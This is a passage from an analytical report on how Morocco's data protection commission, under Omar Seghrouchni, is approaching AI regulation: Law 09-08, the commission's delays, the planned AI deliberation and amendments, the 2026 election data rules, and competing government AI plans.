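Seghrouchni also says that data protection attracts business. He argued in December 2025 that foreign investors must usually obey data protection rules at home and need the same protection where they invest, so good Moroccan rules reassure them. In the April supplement, a Moroccan start-up that makes AI software for farms credited its compliance with Law 09-08 for the software's use in several EU countries. This is slight evidence, because the start-up was speaking at a signing ceremony for a CNDP programme, and anyone who handles personal data in the EU has to comply with the GDPR anyway.

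Europe could confirm the advantage by recognising Moroccan data protection as adequate, which would let personal data flow from the EU to Morocco without extra safeguards. Morocco applied when the CNDP was new. Seghrouchni said in early 2025 that Europe had first postponed the request until the GDPR was ready and then given priority to countries it had already approved. Talks were still informal then. Until they succeed, Moroccan firms bear the cost of complying with European-style rules without the main commercial benefit.

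He has resisted letting individual firms use compliance as a selling point. When the Artemis interviewer suggested a quality label, he asked whether every driver who stopped at a red light should get a sweet. This fits his view that the law binds everyone, but a label might have helped small companies recover some of their costs.

He made the claim most boldly in a talk in Merzouga on 19 June 2026. According to iAfrica, he spoke during a five-day programme that the ministry's Jazari Institute organised as part of the "AI Made in Morocco" strategy. He argued that data protection and faster AI development go together, and Yao reported his slogan that AI cannot succeed without protecting data. This is false as a statement about business, because several of the world's leading AI companies grew up in the United States, which had no general federal data protection law. It is more plausible as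 a statement about public trust, since patients who expect their records to leak may refuse to share them.

### The delays he concedes

When the Artemis interviewer raised companies' complaints about slow declarations and authorisations, Seghrouchni began his answer, "First, they are right." He said the CNDP needed more resources and had reached the limit of what it could ask of its staff. He gave no figures for processing times.

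The commission has tried to reduce the work each filing requires. Its decisions on particular types of processing are meant to simplify notification, according to Chambers, and with the form for hospital cameras, hospitals don't each have to draft an application from scratch. In November 2025 the CNDP also signed an agreement with the employers' federation, the CGEM, to give the federation's members training and access to an online notification system. These steps should help with routine cases but will do less for a company whose unusual AI system fits no standard form.

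Seghrouchni accepts that rules can do harm, and warned in December 2025 that "static over-regulation", out of step with society's needs, could make Morocco miss opportunities. The 2009 law may be an example. El Khyat reported that proposed amendments had reached the government's General Secretariat by November 2026, but Morocco had not adopted them.

Compliance may also cost companies more in future. Since July 2020 the CNDP has helped organisations comply free of charge, partly through the DATA-TIKA programme. In April 2026 Seghrouchni said this could not last, because it was like the tax office preparing companies' accounts. He wants data protection officers, employed by one organisation or shared between several, to take over the work.

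## What new rules has he called for, and what has come of them?

Seghrouchni has called for a CNDP deliberation on how Law 09-08 applies to AI and for a revision of the law itself. By late November 2026, twenty months after the CNDP announced work on the deliberation, there was no public sign that it had adopted one. The revision had reached the government's general secretariat but not parliament.

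### The deliberation on AI

The CNDP compared how other countries handle AI and consulted foreign data protection authorities before it announced this work in March 2025, according to TelQuel Impact. It then planned to hear from Moroccan and international experts, scientific and professional organisations, institutions and civil society associations. People denied a loan or a job through an automated system could presumably take part only through an association.

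An unsigned article in the April 2026 supplement lists the main topics: technical documentation, data protection impact assessments, human oversight, privacy by design and the ability to prove compliance. Some of these go further than the 2009 law. The CNDP could probably insist on an impact assessment where processing needs its authorisation, because it could withhold that authorisation. Where the law requires only a declaration, the CNDP could do little more than recommend an assessment.

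Seghrouchni said in the same supplement that the hearings had begun in March 2025. He called the text "this coming deliberation" and presented it as a way to provide the necessary details until the law changes. He did not give a date for it or say whom the commission had heard.

Nothing suggests that the text has appeared since. On its website, CNDP (2026) listed eight news items from April to October 2026, most of them about training and agreements, and none about a deliberation on AI. The commission could have adopted the text without listing it as news, but that seems unlikely for a decision it had announced so publicly.

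Twenty months is not unusually long for the CNDP. An expert group under it took from 2022 to 2025 to produce a report on genetic data, with 17 recommendations on matters such as consent, security and sharing. The commission moved faster on facial recognition, going from a moratorium to a deliberation on proof-of-life checks in under a year. But that deliberation covered only one use of one technology, while a text on AI has to work for credit scores, hospital software and chatbots.

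The state is already gathering training data. On 10 November 2026 Ahmed Rahhou, the minister for AI and digital transition, told a parliamentary committee about work on a national collection of Moroccan content. Hespress reported that the collection included 150 gigabytes of documents and 10,000 hours of recordings in Moroccan Arabic. Law 09-08 applies to recordings of identifiable speakers, but the people preparing the recordings do not have the guidance on training data that Seghrouchni promised in April.

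### What he wants to change in Law 09-08

Seghrouchni wants to amend the law rather than replace it. In early 2025 he told the Lettre d'Artemis that it had been "a good law" in 2009 and that its spirit should remain. He said work on the changes had been going on for months "and even years". He also linked the pace of the changes to public attitudes, because he thinks people accept and apply a law only when they are mature enough for it.

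Seghrouchni wants penalties that deter and, later, a move from prior declarations to accountability, with companies keeping registers that he compared to a set of accounts. The two demands depend on each other. Accountability would spare companies much of the waiting they complain about, but the commission would learn of a bad practice only if it inspected the company or someone complained.

A simple calculation shows why he wants to change the penalties first. Suppose the CNDP inspects one company in a hundred each year and always fines offenders 200,000 dirhams, the maximum for refusing people access to their data. Breaking that rule would then cost a company 2,000 dirhams a year on average, probably less than complying would. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, a maximum more than a thousand times higher. Seghrouchni did not say how large the new fines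 should be. Larger fines would achieve little without more inspections, and the CNDP needs staff to carry those out.

His third demand was for clearer terms with the large technology companies, but he gave no details. The most useful change would probably be to extend the existing rules to foreign developers with no equipment in Morocco.

His fourth demand, for rules on exchanging personal data internationally, relates to Morocco's request for European recognition. He described that request as economic and political as well as technical, and was confident it could get the same priority as immigration. Stronger penalties would also help the request, because the GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country's data protection authority has adequate enforcement powers.

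Finally, he wants to protect "white hats", people who look for security flaws and report them responsibly. A researcher who tests a hospital's website without permission can look like an intruder, and may see patients' files while proving a flaw exists. A revised Law 09-08 could excuse the researcher for handling those files, but protecting the researcher from prosecution for breaking in would probably require a change to criminal law as well. The same problem arises with AI, because showing that a chatbot reveals personal data from its training involves extracting some of that data.

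### How far the revision has got

In July 2026 Seghrouchni told Hespress that the revision would keep the law's basic principles and extend its scope to new developments, including AI, blockchain and precision medicine (treatment tailored to a patient's genes and other characteristics). Blockchains are shared records designed to be very hard to alter, so they conflict with the right to erasure much as trained models do.

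He said he wanted to balance innovation with people's rights. In the remarks Hespress quoted, he did not mention any of the five demands from early 2025. He also organised the reform around technologies, although he had said that the CNDP regulates uses. The two approaches are compatible if the new articles set conditions for using AI on personal data. But an article that defined AI by the methods of 2026 could soon be out of date.

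The latest news is from 22 November 2026, when Hespress reported that the CNDP and the Ministry of Justice had prepared the amendments and that the general secretariat had received them. The secretariat, which checks the legal drafting of bills, was still discussing the text with the CNDP. Hespress relied on an unnamed official who declined to give further details. El Khyat's account a day later was based on the Hespress report, so it is not independent confirmation. She added that neither the full text nor a final timetable was public.

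So nobody outside the process can tell whether the bill contains deterrent fines, accountability or protection for researchers. The government must still approve it and both houses of parliament must vote on it, and either could change it.

### The September 2026 election rules

The CNDP briefed the political parties ahead of the elections to the House of Representatives on 23 September 2026, without waiting for new legislation. On 28 August, after the briefing, it published ten rules for voters to read as well. Akhbarona's *قبيل انتخابات 23 شتنبر.. لجنة حماية المعطيات تضع 10 قواعد أمام الأحزاب* (2026) lists the rules, and Le360's *Législatives 2026* gives the legal articles on which they are based.

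The only rule that mentions AI requires parties and candidates to flag any content that AI has produced. One of its legal bases, Article 447-2 of the Penal Code, punishes people who publish a montage of someone's words or pictures without consent. That covers a deepfake of a rival candidate but not a leaflet about road repairs written by a chatbot, so a duty to label the leaflet would have to come from the organic law on the House of Representatives.

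The other rules matter for AI too. Suppose a party gives a model its list of telephone numbers and asks it to predict who might vote for the party, then sends those people tailored messages. Several rules would apply:

- The party has to notify the CNDP before it starts.
- It needs explicit consent to use people's political opinions. The party could object that a prediction is only a guess, but the guess is useful to it precisely because it may reveal an opinion.
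- It needs prior consent to send the messages.
- If another company runs the model, the party needs a contract with it that complies with Law 09-08, and if the data go abroad, the rules on transfers apply.

In this example the 2009 law governs a new tool much as Seghrouchni says it can.

There is little evidence about enforcement. The CNDP offered a telephone line, 3020, for questions and follow-up, but neither news report mentions inspections or penalties. Nothing on the commission's news list up to late October concerns a complaint or sanction from the campaign. The CNDP has not usually published its decisions against offenders, so this does not show that the parties followed the rules or that the commission did nothing. Fatima Saadi, one of its commissioners, said in April 2026 that it had stepped in during earlier elections over "intrusive SMS", but she did not say what happened to the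 senders.

The timing also made enforcement difficult, because voters received the rules 26 days before the vote. The commission already struggled to handle its files, so someone who complained about a message in mid-September could hardly expect a decision before election day.

### What other Moroccan bodies want

Seghrouchni's approach is to apply the existing law, clarify it by deliberation and then revise it. The first two steps do not need parliament, which is the approach's main advantage. Its main weakness is that it covers only personal data, while the other proposals mostly go beyond that.

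The National Human Rights Council has called for a national AI strategy. In 2022, its chairperson was concerned about discrimination, which a model can cause even when its developer collected and stored the data lawfully. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which advises the government and parliament, has issued an opinion on AI as a development issue. UNESCO has assessed Morocco's readiness for AI by examining its laws, economy, education, infrastructure and culture. All three treat data protection as one part of a larger policy.

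The government has since announced a strategy similar to the one the human rights council wanted. In November 2026 Rahhou presented a roadmap called "Morocco for AI 2030", with ten programmes in three groups: sovereignty and trust, innovation and competitiveness, and adoption and impact. He argued for a legal framework, telling the committee that people will use AI whatever the state does and that a ban would be the riskiest choice because it would leave them without guidance.

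A week later, he described the AI law he had in mind. According to Hespress, it would forbid some uses, require prior authorisation, a declaration or tracking for others, and leave the rest unrestricted. His example of a forbidden use was exploiting someone's voice or image without their consent. He also said Morocco would probably not adopt social scoring, in which a state gives citizens points for their behaviour and punishes those with low scores. The law was still being considered and discussed.

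Rahhou said that the law would only define how people may use the technology, not judge whether it was good or bad, which is close to Seghrouchni's own principle. Rahhou also said that other countries with AI laws, including those in the European Union, had taken the same approach. This is only partly true, because the EU's AI Act bans or restricts certain uses but also places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models.

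The two plans could still conflict. Seghrouchni wants eventually to replace prior filings with registers, while Rahhou's law would introduce new authorisations. A bank with a credit-scoring model might no longer have to make a prior filing, but have to apply for an authorisation instead. Rahhou did not say who would grant the authorisations. If the CNDP granted them, it would need far more staff, and if another body did, the two would have to agree on cases that involve personal data.

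Others have also proposed laws and institutions. In June 2026 the previous minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, told a member of parliament in a written answer that her ministry was preparing a bill on digital administration, with provisions on AI, that took account of data protection and information security, according to the Moroccan news site Ahdath.info. The ministry was also creating a directorate to write and carry out AI policy. The same month, *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA* (Chaker, 2026) reported on a member's bill to create a national AI agency, and Hanaa Belkheir explained the bill to the newspaper Le Matin. An agency could gather expertise that the CNDP lacks and look at AI systems that use no personal data. But with a ministry directorate, an agency and the CNDP all working on AI, a company might not know whose answer to rely on.

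### Teaching before punishing

The effect of any new rules Morocco adopts will depend on whether anyone enforces them. In early 2025, the Artemis interviewer suggested that the CNDP had favoured teaching and used few sanctions, and asked whether it was time to change strategy. Seghrouchni answered that it made sense to impose more sanctions now because the commission had started by teaching. He added that people blame reformers for wanting a reform, and then for not having carried it out sooner.

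He has a point about fairness, since people learn little from a fine for breaking a rule they have never heard of, and many organisations apparently still don't know the rules. Lahcen Madi, another CNDP commissioner, said in April 2026 that associations had "a weak knowledge" of personal data and of the commission's role. Seghrouchni saw it as progress that even people who broke the law had begun to talk about data protection.

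But the argument for teaching before sanctioning could be used to delay sanctions indefinitely, because there will always be someone left to teach. Madi was speaking 17 years after the law came into force and more than five years after the CNDP began its DATA-TIKA programme. Large companies, ministries and telecoms operators have had ample time to learn the rules. Seghrouchni said in the same interview that most telecoms operators complied and that the larger businesses had made good progress. He expected smaller ones to progress faster once the CNDP started imposing sanctions. If he was right, sanctions also help organisations learn the rules, and the CNDP could have used them earlier against those that knew the law and ignored it.

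He gave no figures for measuring his promise of more inspections, either then or in April 2026. The commission's recent news is still mostly about teaching. In October 2026, for example, it announced a plan to train 20,000 young people in privacy. This is only weak evidence that little has changed, because inspections attract less publicity than signing ceremonies. The CNDP could settle the question by publishing how many inspections it carries out each year and how many end in a penalty.
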